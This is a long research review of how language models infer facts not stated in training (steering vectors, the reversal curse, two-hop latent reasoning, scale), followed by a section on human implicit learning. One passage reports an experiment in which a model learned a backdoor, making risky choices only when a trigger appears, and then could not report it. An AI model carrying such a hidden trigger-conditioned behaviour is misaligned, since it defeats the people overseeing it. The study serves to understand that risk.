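The model must still put a shared internal value into words. The documents about City 50337 trained it only to produce distances and directions, yet it could also name the city. An earlier paper, *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), suggests where that ability comes from. It studies facts that the training data states outright. For example, a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese.

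Feng and colleagues describe three groups of components. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components process the question and produce a representation of John Doe that retrieves the fact. Downstream components convert the retrieved "Tokyo" to "Japanese". Fine-tuning needs to change only the informative components because pretraining has already built the others.

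To test this, the researchers froze different layers of OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, during fine-tuning. They measured the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is again the best. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo but could hardly use the fact to work out the language of his city. The right answer had an average rank of 6.50, compared with 0.00 when no layers were frozen. Freezing the last eight layers instead barely affected these questions, but it hurt performance on another kind. A model that had learned the name of Tokyo's mayor could no longer name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. In every case the model could still repeat the fact perfectly, but its ability to use the fact in other ways depended on where training had stored it.

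*Dynamic Weight Grafting* also reports two places where models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning: where the model processes the name of the person or thing the fact is about, and at the last position before the answer. Either can be enough by itself, but sometimes the model needs both.

Feng and colleagues then asked how the downstream components arise. They assigned random animals to cities and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". One model learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" implications, one learned the implications first, and one learned both mixed together. All three learned the training data. The researchers then taught each model "dax" facts about new people and tested it on the "wug" implications. The model that had seen the implications first did much worse than the other two.

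The proposed reason is that a model that has already stored a fact can learn its implication by building a component that retrieves the fact and converts it into the implication. If the model hasn't stored the fact yet, it can only memorise the implication. Because pretraining data is shuffled, a model often trains on the implications of facts it has already stored, which gives it many chances to build such components.

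The researchers also tried to move these components from one model to another. They took the weight changes from the stage in which a model learned the implications and added them to a copy that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the implications of the copy's own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used the weight changes from training on the implications without the facts, the average rank was 8.38. So the added weights contained something close to a general procedure for getting from city to animal, along with some memorised answers.

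The model trained on the implications first still generalised a little, which Feng and colleagues attribute to an additional mechanism they haven't identified. The effect also appeared only at certain learning rates, which control the size of each update.

Pretraining text contains many passages in which a mention of Paris comes before something about France, French food or the city's name, so on this account the model already has components that produce these words. If training on distances makes the model represent City 50337 the way it represents Paris, those components can produce the same words for City 50337. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, because the facts in their data were stated rather than implied.

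### A direction the model already uses

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea on Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter on a single layer, which confined everything the model learned to that layer. They used the function 3x + 2, the hidden city Tokyo, and a third task in which the model learned to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices.

They then measured what the adapter contributed by subtracting the layer's output without it from the output with it, which gives one difference vector for each token. The researchers collected 20 vectors from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet before Trafalgar. They compared every pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring the sign, almost all the values were close to 1. Although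 an adapter can add a different vector to every token, these had learned to add nearly the same one, in varying amounts, to the tokens in both texts.

To test whether that direction was enough without the rest of the adapter, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed steering vector, the average of the difference vectors. For 3x + 2, the vector worked about as well as the adapter when added at some early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised worse overall.

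Finally, they trained a steering vector on the same data without an adapter, starting from random values. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the tokens of the label, such as "City 12345". These vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on questions that were not in the training data.

A fixed list of numbers added at a label contains no procedure for calculating distances or naming a country, so the rest of the network, which training left unchanged, has to do that. This is the strongest evidence that pretraining supplies the words. Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the model already represents the concept and that existing circuits use that representation for many purposes. Under this hypothesis, training on distances finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the representation, because that improves the predicted distances. The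 model can then also give the name and the country, since other circuits use the same representation.

Other researchers have found that single vectors can account for much of the effect of fine-tuning in different settings. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that one vector reproduces the trained behaviour in tasks about self-description. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found that added vectors explain a large part of the gain from training models to reason.

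### What the steering-vector account leaves out

The account fits a restricted version of the experiment better than the original. When Wang and colleagues trained adapters on every layer, the models almost completely failed to generalise on the function and city tasks. Limiting training to one layer may therefore have produced both the successful generalisation and the simple mechanism. The experiments show that a steering vector is enough to produce inductive OOCR, but not that GPT-3.5, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect, learned one.

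The Gemma models also had an easier task because each had only one hidden city or function to learn. In *Connecting the Dots*, each model had to match several cities or functions to the right labels, which a single vector that pushes everything towards Tokyo could not do. The model would need a separate vector for each label and a way to apply each one in the right place. That is plausible, but in the direct training runs the researchers chose where to add the vector, so the model didn't have to learn this.

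The learned vectors also differ from those most people would expect from the hypothesis. If training makes "City 12345" resemble London, an obvious way to calculate the vector is to average the model's activations for "London" and subtract its activations for the label. Adding this vector works well in early layers, but the vectors that training finds have very low cosine similarity with it. Training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that set the random starting point) also produced vectors for the same function that weren't very similar to each other. If the model has one direction for the concept, training apparently doesn't have to find it.

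In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests. They found that vectors produced by different methods use interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. They could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and some of the entries that mattered were the same across methods. Two vectors can therefore be dissimilar overall and still have the same effect. Nobody has shown this for cities and functions, but if it holds there too, the low similarities would be a much smaller problem for the hypothesis.

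Interpreting the vectors also gave mixed results. A technique called the logit lens lists the words a vector most directly promotes. For a model trained to choose safely, the list included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. For Tokyo, the top entries were "teger", a rare Chinese character and "URI", with nothing about Japan. The Tokyo vector may have effects through later layers that this technique can't detect, but the list gives no evidence that the vector points to a ready-made concept of Tokyo.

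In a fourth task, the model learned a backdoor, making risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One vector added at the last token produced the right choices almost every time on new examples of the training task, even though the vector is the same with or without the trigger. Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence that it works by changing how that token attends to the trigger. But when they asked the models about the backdoor, both the adapters and the vectors did worse than the original model. Because the adapters failed too, the task can't show whether some kinds of inductive OOCR need more than a steering vector. It does show that a model can apply a condition almost perfectly in its training task and be unable to report it.

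### Does training only trigger a concept that was already there?

When *Connecting the Dots* appeared, commenters in an online forum argued that its results were less surprising than they looked. GPT-3.5 could already discuss a function such as x − 176 when a prompt described it, so they reasoned that the model must be able to represent the function internally. On their account, an unfamiliar label at first activates all such representations very slightly, and each training step strengthens its connection to the one that improves the predictions. Eventually the label activates that representation strongly, and the model can define, invert or describe the function, just as it could when a prompt described it. They concluded that fine-tuning adds only the connection from label to concept, and that calling this "reasoning" overstates it.

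A model can form a concept that never appeared in pretraining by combining ideas it already has. It can write about Gandalf as a Martian pirate this way, and x + 883 is a much simpler combination. The experiment with large random constants therefore doesn't refute the objection.

The objection explains many of the results, including why a steering vector can be enough and why the model can state something it was never trained to state. It also fits failures such as GPT-3.5's preference for Istanbul over Ankara, if well-known cities are easier to trigger. And it fits the poor results of distance training on Park's invented cities, since the models had no concept of those cities to trigger.

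It is a weaker explanation of how training finds the right value. The hidden ones and zeros in the Parity Learning task show this best. GPT-3.5 certainly had concepts of 0 and 1, but a single document may give no indication of which one a variable should trigger. Suppose a learner treats the variables as independent and gives each one a probability pᵢ of being 1. For a sum of four different variables, the probability that the sum is odd is

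½ [1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)(1 − 2p₄)].

At the start, every pᵢ is ½ and every bracket is 0. A small change to one probability leaves the product at 0, so the gradient is 0 for all four variables. The document can't strengthen the connection for any one variable until the learner has moved away from ½ on the other three. (Some documents repeat a variable, and a repeated pair always adds up to an even number, so a few sums may depend on a single variable and let the learner start moving.) A language model differs from this simple learner, but the calculation shows that training does not always strengthen the right connection at every step. What a model learns from one document can depend on what it has already inferred from others.

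The models of Noroozizadeh and colleagues are a second problem for the objection. They started untrained, so they had no concept of a path to trigger, yet they built a representation that combined thousands of separate pairs. Huang and colleagues' one-layer model also learned its cities and languages from scratch. But these models can't describe what they have learned, so they are evidence about how training combines observations and don't contradict the objection's explanation of verbalisation.

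A third difficulty is that the models in *Connecting the Dots* were much more reliable at predicting training data than at stating the latent variable. If the label triggers one concept and everything else follows from it, a model that predicts a function well should also define it well. In an informal check, the original team found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well each model predicted a function's outputs for inputs outside the training range and how well it wrote the definition. Arithmetic mistakes and a tendency to print odd fragments of code could account for some of this, but the weak correlation still suggests that the models often learned something that helped with prediction and was only loosely connected to a concept they could name.

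*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. This distinction matters less than it might seem for a developer who tries to keep a fact out of a model by deleting documents, because the model could state the fact either way.

The newest evidence suggests that knowing a concept is not enough for a model to infer a rule based on it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took 70 relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned random labels to the possible answers. The crab might stand for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned models on statements about a fictional book, such as that the emblem of Italy shows the crab, without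 mentioning continents. A model that had inferred the rule would also say that the emblem of Munich shows the crab.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original relation from the model's activations. In each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy predicted how well the model would generalise to new places, with a correlation across relations of between 0.87 and 0.92 (1 would be perfect). The model's accuracy in stating the original facts was a poorer predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. When the researchers controlled for the other measure, the probe's correlations fell to between 0.79 and 0.86, and those for stating the facts fell to between 0.40 and 0.58.

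A model can therefore state which continent Munich is in but be unable to build on that fact. This corrects the forum objection, which infers that training can readily connect a label to a concept if the model can discuss it. Whether training can make that connection seems to depend on whether the concept is in a simple enough form for small weight changes to reach. That would also fit the success of steering vectors, which can only push activations in one direction.

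The models' mistakes also support this finding. When a model gave the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated it back into the continent or other answer it stood for. The probe's three top-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's own top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors therefore had some other explanation. The main result is also a correlation, since the researchers didn't test whether making a relation easier to read improved generalisation. They asked the models only to apply the hidden rule, not to state it.

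## When does the inference fail, and do larger models do it better?

A model can have learned a fact and still be unable to draw inferences from it, as Mehri and Schütze found with continents and animals. The best-known failure of this kind involves a single stated fact and requires no inference across documents.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They worded each fact 30 ways, and in one set of facts the description always came before the name. Given a description from this set, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it gave the right description 0.1% of the time. In a second set, where the name came first, the model described the person correctly half the time but never gave the right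 name from the description. It assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reverse even weakly.

The model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it has the necessary logic. Adding other facts in both orders didn't help, nor did using more data or switching to a different family of models.

A theorem in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the failure for a simplified transformer. The model's scores can be laid out in a table with a row for each name in a question and a column for each possible answer. Training on the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer raises the score in his row and her column. The reverse question uses the score in her row and his column, which that training leaves at zero. In the earlier example, Bob's row already had an entry for Paris that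 matched Alice's, so training could copy the rest of the pattern, but Mary Lee Pfeiffer's row has no such match.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares training methods that can produce reversal. These methods worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the name it would later have to supply. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

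GPT-3.5's success at inverting functions in *Connecting the Dots* doesn't contradict the reversal curse. When the model is asked which input makes a named function output 33, the question still contains the function's name. The model can therefore recall the function from its name, which is the direction it learned, and then only has to do the arithmetic. An equivalent test of the reversal curse would give the model the definition and ask for the function's random six-letter name. GPT-3.5 did beat the baseline at picking the name that matched a definition, but picking a name is easier than producing one.

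Newer models show the same difference between recognising an answer and producing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in the order of the Wikipedia text and in reverse. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones correctly when it couldn't reason first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Letting GPT-5 reason first cut the gap between its direct and reverse scores from 9 points to 2.

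The gap was much larger in 2023. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named them 79% of the time, but given those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 tests use different facts, and nobody outside the companies knows how often each fact appears in each order in the pretraining data. GPT-5 may be better at reversing facts, or its training data may have included more of them in both orders.

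Training on more text may not be enough for models to recall rare facts in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. A fact that appears only a few times may never appear in reverse. The same should apply to inferred knowledge, so a model that can identify City 50337 as Paris might fail to produce that label when asked for the ID number of Paris.

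### Combining facts without writing out the steps

Some conclusions depend on two facts that a model learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing." They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts from every chain. For 450 chains, they also trained the models to answer a question that combines the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both with and without written steps.

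The researchers then asked the combined question about the other 243 chains. The four models knew the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but none did better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on the marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, in a form that doesn't work as the input for looking up the spouse's birthplace. The order in which the layers store the facts can't explain a success rate near zero. A model processes a prompt layer by layer, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace, but facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into later ones, which made almost no difference.

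The models did better when both facts were in the same training document, or when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that Scala is the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, then asked who created her favourite language without naming it. Across 63 types of question, the model was right about 20% of the time. Its score could have been roughly 65% at most, because it got the real-world fact right only about that often. The food questions about City 50337 also combine a new link, from the label to Paris, with one from pretraining, from Paris to French cooking.

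Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the same failure in pretraining. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. They trained small models from scratch on everyone's biography. For one group, the exposed people, the data also included sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The other group, the held-out people, had only biographies whose sentences each gave a single fact, and their friends and enemies were all held out too.

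The researchers fine-tuned the model on two-step questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on everyone else. With the best of nine data formats, it correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the remaining exposed people. It never answered more than 2% correctly for held-out people, even in a run where it could answer 97% of questions about their separate facts.

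The 76% may overstate how often the model combined facts. The formats that worked included sentences that gave a friend's birthday without naming the friend, so the model may have read the answer during pretraining. Formats that always named the friend scored 2%. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences taught associations specific to each person rather than a reusable procedure.

Models do much better with real facts. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose combinations that models were unlikely to have memorised and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for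 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for the older GPT-4. No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions.

| Study | Source of the facts | Two-step accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues | One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues | Both from pretraining, held-out people | 1–2% |
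| Karmim and colleagues | Both from pretraining, exposed people | Up to 76% |
| Greenblatt | Both from pretraining, real facts | 9.7% (GPT-4) to 60% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Greenblatt's highest scores depend on filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model more computation without any written reasoning. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning also can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%.

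Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about someone only if it saw combined facts about that person in pretraining. This can't be true in general, because a model combined facts about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who appeared in no pretraining text. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the results. In its experiments on abstract symbols, a model could use an unfamiliar fact as the first step of a chain, but could use a fact as the second step only if that fact had already been a second step in training.

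Pretraining text probably contains many indirect references to Scala and its creator. By contrast, neither the birthdays of held-out people nor Hay's birthplace had ever been the second step of a chain. This suggests that success depends on how training has used the second fact, regardless of whom the question is about. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, but it fits all five rows of the table.

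Longer chains may be much harder to learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that the training data needed grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, which would help explain why Greenblatt's models fail at four steps.

These failures limit a model's use of inferred knowledge more than its ability to infer it. The model doesn't have to chain together the distances to City 50337, because training on each one adjusts the same weights. But a conclusion that requires two newly inferred facts should be hard to reach without written steps, and GPT-3.5 did have difficulty applying one newly learned function to the output of another. The limit largely disappears when a model can write out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions that way.

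### Working out which description fits

The chatbot experiments of Imran and colleagues test whether a model can identify which description from its training fits the replies it sees. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. The chatbots were Pangolin, which replies in German; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model example replies, presented as its own, and asked it for its name.

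When given one or more example replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time with no examples, so the replies added about 35 percentage points to an already strong tendency. Examples of Axolotl's replies made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the chatbots.

A second experiment is closer to inductive OOCR because it also put the observations in the training data. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned the models in seven stages, on replies in which more and more of the words began with vowels. None of this training mentioned Axolotl. After four stages, half the words in GPT-4o's replies began with vowels. A copy that had never seen the descriptions needed all seven stages to reach that level.

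GPT-4o also began to call itself Axolotl more often, but this peaked after the second stage and had fallen below its starting level by the sixth. By then the model behaved more like Axolotl than ever, but it had become worse at naming Axolotl as the explanation for its behaviour. It may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on new data. The study shows that this kind of inference is possible, but with one success among three chatbots, it gives little idea of how common it is.

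### Does scale help?

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*, but this doesn't show that size was the reason. OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models differ in size, design or training data, or exactly how its service fine-tunes each one. The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Greenblatt's results show large gains between generations of models, but Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better.

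Comparisons within a single family of models are less encouraging. Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse at every size of GPT-3 they tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Karmim and colleagues trained models of 124, 354 and 774 million parameters without the combined sentences, and all three scored 1% on two-step questions about held-out people. But those three models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers' argument that more parameters can't replace missing training examples is untested in large models.

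The most relevant controlled experiment is in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* by Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025). They pretrained models of many sizes from scratch on statements that linked two things by a relation, such as father or grandfather. The statements followed unstated rules, for example that a father's father is a grandfather. The models had to complete links that were missing from the data but followed from the rules, choosing each answer from ten options. To do this, a model must infer a general rule from scattered examples and apply it to a new case.

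Larger models always fitted the training data better but didn't always infer the missing links better. With long training, the error on missing links fell as models grew and then rose again, because the largest ones overfitted. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, large models could match the best result, but smaller ones could reach it too. The minimum size needed depended on how complicated the web of relations was. Each parameter supported at most about 0.008 bits of information for this kind of reasoning, so a model needs at least about 125 parameters per bit, far more than it needs to memorise the same information.

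This is evidence against the view that a bigger model always infers more. It is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which train on text far more varied and complicated than these artificial relations and rarely repeat a small dataset many times. A model that is too small for its data would still benefit from being larger.

Larger models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts the model had stored but couldn't recall. Larger models therefore have more facts to infer from, such as the locations of obscure cities, but are not necessarily better at inference. Separating the two effects would require running the original five tasks on a series of models that differ only in size,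 which none of these studies does.

### Models that stop at a given year

A model trained only on old text offers a more natural test. If it could state a discovery made after its training data ends, and no later text had slipped in, it must have inferred the discovery from earlier evidence. The AI researcher David Duvenaud and colleagues released such a model, talkie, in April 2026. According to its model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The page also offers a modern model of identical design for comparison. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a smaller model with a 1913 cutoff.

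Results on later discoveries have yet to appear. Luo and colleagues test their model on 2,344 historical events to see how much it knows and whether its knowledge stops at its cutoff. The talkie team measured how surprising short descriptions of events were to the model. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect if the model hadn't predicted these events, but most historical events don't follow from earlier documents the way some scientific discoveries might. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes whether a model can anticipate later discoveries as the larger question behind the project, and reports that the team planned a much bigger model for the summer of 2026.

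Keeping later text out of a model's training data is difficult. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie could state that Franklin D. Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937. Training data that included text about his presidency could also have included text about a 1930s discovery, so researchers would need to search carefully for leaks before counting a correct answer about such a discovery as inference.

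### From purpose-built data to pretraining

The fine-tuning data in these experiments is concentrated. If the roughly 5,000 documents about City 50337 were the only relevant ones in a pretraining set of a billion, only one document in every 200,000 would be about the city. The small updates from these documents would still add up, but the model would learn much else between them, which could weaken what it had learned about the city.

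Karmim and colleagues saw something like this on a small scale. In one run, combined facts about exposed people made up 70% of the training mixture, and the model's accuracy on single facts about held-out people was 40%, compared with 97% in another run. They think the extra material diluted the biographies. Large models also recall rare facts less reliably than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from its most popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

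Real evidence is also messier than the evidence in the city experiment. Every document about the hidden city used the same label, so the model could link everything it learned about the city to that label. Documents about a real secret may use different names, or none, and a model would first have to learn that they concern the same thing. The errors in the city experiment were random and cancelled out, whereas writers who copy from each other repeat the same error.

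Other features of pretraining should make inference easier. Ordinary text gives the same fact in many wordings and sometimes in both orders, which helps with the reversal problem. It also often puts related facts in one document, which let the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiments combine them. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents could serve the same purpose as their specially written sentences. Pretraining also shapes a model's representations from the beginning, which determined whether inference worked for Park's invented cities.

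Which influence is stronger probably depends on the subject. A well-known subject comes with many documents, varied wording and a representation that the model already uses for other purposes, so the model only has to connect the missing fact to that representation. An obscure subject has few of these advantages, so a model that fails to infer an obscure fact from ordinary pretraining data might still infer a better documented one. Likewise, success with Paris is weak evidence that a model could infer a secret that only a handful of documents touch on.

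## How do people come to report regularities they were never taught?

People can also use regularities they cannot state. Native English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, but few could write down the rule for ordering adjectives. Psychologists call it implicit learning when a person acquires a regularity without intending to and cannot fully report it afterwards. Arthur Reber coined the term in 1967, and Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, writes that the field grew mainly from the end of the 1980s.

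Psychologists agree that people often perform better than their reports suggest, but they disagree about why. The learners may be unaware of what they know, or the experimenters may have asked about something the learners never learned. Either could also explain why a model predicts a function's outputs well but can't define the function.

### Three experiments in which performance outran report

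Reber's participants memorised strings of letters from a finite-state grammar, a small network of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. A string is grammatical if its letters match, in order, those on a path of arrows from the start to an exit. One such grammar produces both MTTV and MTTTVT, because an arrow labelled T loops back to the same point and can add any number of Ts.

The participants then judged which of 44 new strings followed the grammar. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994), a critical review of the field, reports that the participants classified 79% of the strings correctly, while guessing would give about half. Yet they couldn't state the rules they seemed to be using.

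Nissen and Bullemer (1987) measured reaction times. A signal appeared in one of four positions, and participants pressed the matching button as fast as they could. The experimenters didn't tell them that the positions followed a repeating sequence. Patients with amnesia who also took part could not recall the sequence afterwards, even though their responses showed that they had learned something.

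Willingham and colleagues (1989) used the sequence DBCACBDCBA, where each letter stands for a position, and repeated it without a break for 400 trials. Some participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed a sequence, but even they had sped up more than people in Nissen and Bullemer's study who saw the positions in random order.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simulated systems on a computer. In one task, participants ran a sugar factory. They chose the size of the workforce on a scale from 1 to 12 and tried to keep output at a target level. The equation was

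output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1.

The factory is hard to control because its output depends partly on its previous output. Suppose the target is 9 and the last output was 7. Ignoring the random part, a participant who keeps choosing a workforce of 9 gets outputs of 11, 7, 11, 7 and so on. The right choice is 8, because 2 × 8 − 7 = 9. In another task, participants tried to make a simulated person friendly by choosing how to behave towards it, and its replies also depended on its previous attitude.

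Participants controlled the simulated person better in their second block of 30 trials than in their first, but practice didn't improve their answers to a questionnaire about how the task worked. When the experimenters explained the relationship to another group between the two blocks, that group answered more questions correctly but controlled the simulated person no better. Berry and Broadbent also found a negative correlation between control and question answering. The explanation improved control only when participants also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

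### Did the questions ask about what people had learned?

Shanks and St. John argue that results like these don't show unconscious learning unless they meet two criteria. One of these, the information criterion, requires the experimenter to establish that the awareness test tests for the same information that improved participants' performance. If participants learned something simpler than the rule, their failure to state the rule isn't evidence that they were unaware of what they learned.

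Reber's participants may have learned which pairs of letters tend to occur together. To test this, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, made two kinds of ungrammatical strings. Some contained pairs that never occur in the grammar, and others contained only permitted pairs in the wrong places. Participants were good at rejecting strings with forbidden pairs, scoring 22 on a scale where random answers score 0. They were very poor at rejecting strings with misplaced pairs, scoring 7, though this was still better than chance.

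Participants also knew which pairs they had seen. In a recognition test, they rated only 3 of 25 old pairs as less familiar than any new pair. Perruchet and Pacteau then calculated how well someone would judge the strings using only pair frequencies. The result matched the participants' performance, except that participants were also sensitive to how strings began and ended.

People can report some of these fragments without a recognition test. In 1978, Reber and Allen asked participants to justify their judgements as they made them. The participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 judgements, and 30% of the reasons concerned a string's first two letters. An experimenter who asked only for the grammar's rules would have missed these reasons.

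The reaction-time experiments have a similar problem. In the sequence DBCACBDCBA, positions B and C each appear three times and A and D only twice, so a person can respond faster just by preparing for the common positions. Shanks and colleagues (1994) therefore added a group who saw each position as often as in the real sequence, but in a scrambled order. Participants who saw the real sequence but couldn't report any of it sped up no more than this group, so they may have learned nothing about the order.

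People can learn something about the order without learning the whole sequence. For example, the position after C is B two times out of three. Someone who knew only how often each position follows each of the others could predict the next position correctly half the time, while someone who knew only that positions never repeat immediately could do so a third of the time.

The same could be true of the sugar factory. A participant could control it with a list of cases, such as choosing 8 after an output of 7 and 7 after an output of 5. Practice would add cases to the list without revealing the equation, and explaining the equation to participants would not give them the list. Shanks and St. John suggest this kind of explanation for Berry and Broadbent's results. Participants might have been able to report their cases if anyone had asked.

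However, fragments can't explain everything. Altmann and colleagues trained people on letter strings and tested them on sequences of musical tones from the same grammar, with each letter replaced by a tone. Knowing that M often comes before T doesn't help when there are no letters. People still classified the tones better than chance, though the training improved their accuracy by only about 5%. They must have learned something abstract, perhaps just that the first two items are never the same. Shanks and St. John accept the abstraction but point out that people might be able to report something that simple.

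### Could a better question have brought the knowledge out?

Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion requires a test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does. An open request to describe the rules usually fails this criterion because it gives people few cues. In memory experiments by Nelson (1978), people recognised some items they had failed to recall, but didn't recall items they had failed to recognise.

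In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) gave participants better cues by showing them the start of a string, such as VXT, and asking which letters could come next. Participants revealed more knowledge this way than in their free descriptions. Their answers were enough to account for how well they classified whole strings, and by one statistical measure the letter test was more sensitive than the classification task.

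Reber and his colleagues objected to this kind of evidence because someone may choose the right next letter because it feels right, without knowing why, so the test may also measure unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John think this is unlikely when people have unlimited time to reflect, but they concede that they are assuming the test measures only conscious knowledge, and that they may be wrong. They also ask how anyone could show that a test is sensitive enough if free description is the only acceptable test.

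This part of the dispute is the hardest to resolve because a demanding test may miss conscious knowledge, and an easy one may pick up unconscious knowledge. One solution is to find something that affects the two supposed kinds of learning in opposite ways. Hayes and Broadbent (1988) reported such a result. In their experiments, a distracting task interfered with relearning a simple version of the computer-person task more than with relearning a harder version that people couldn't describe. Green and Shanks (1993) could not replicate this result.

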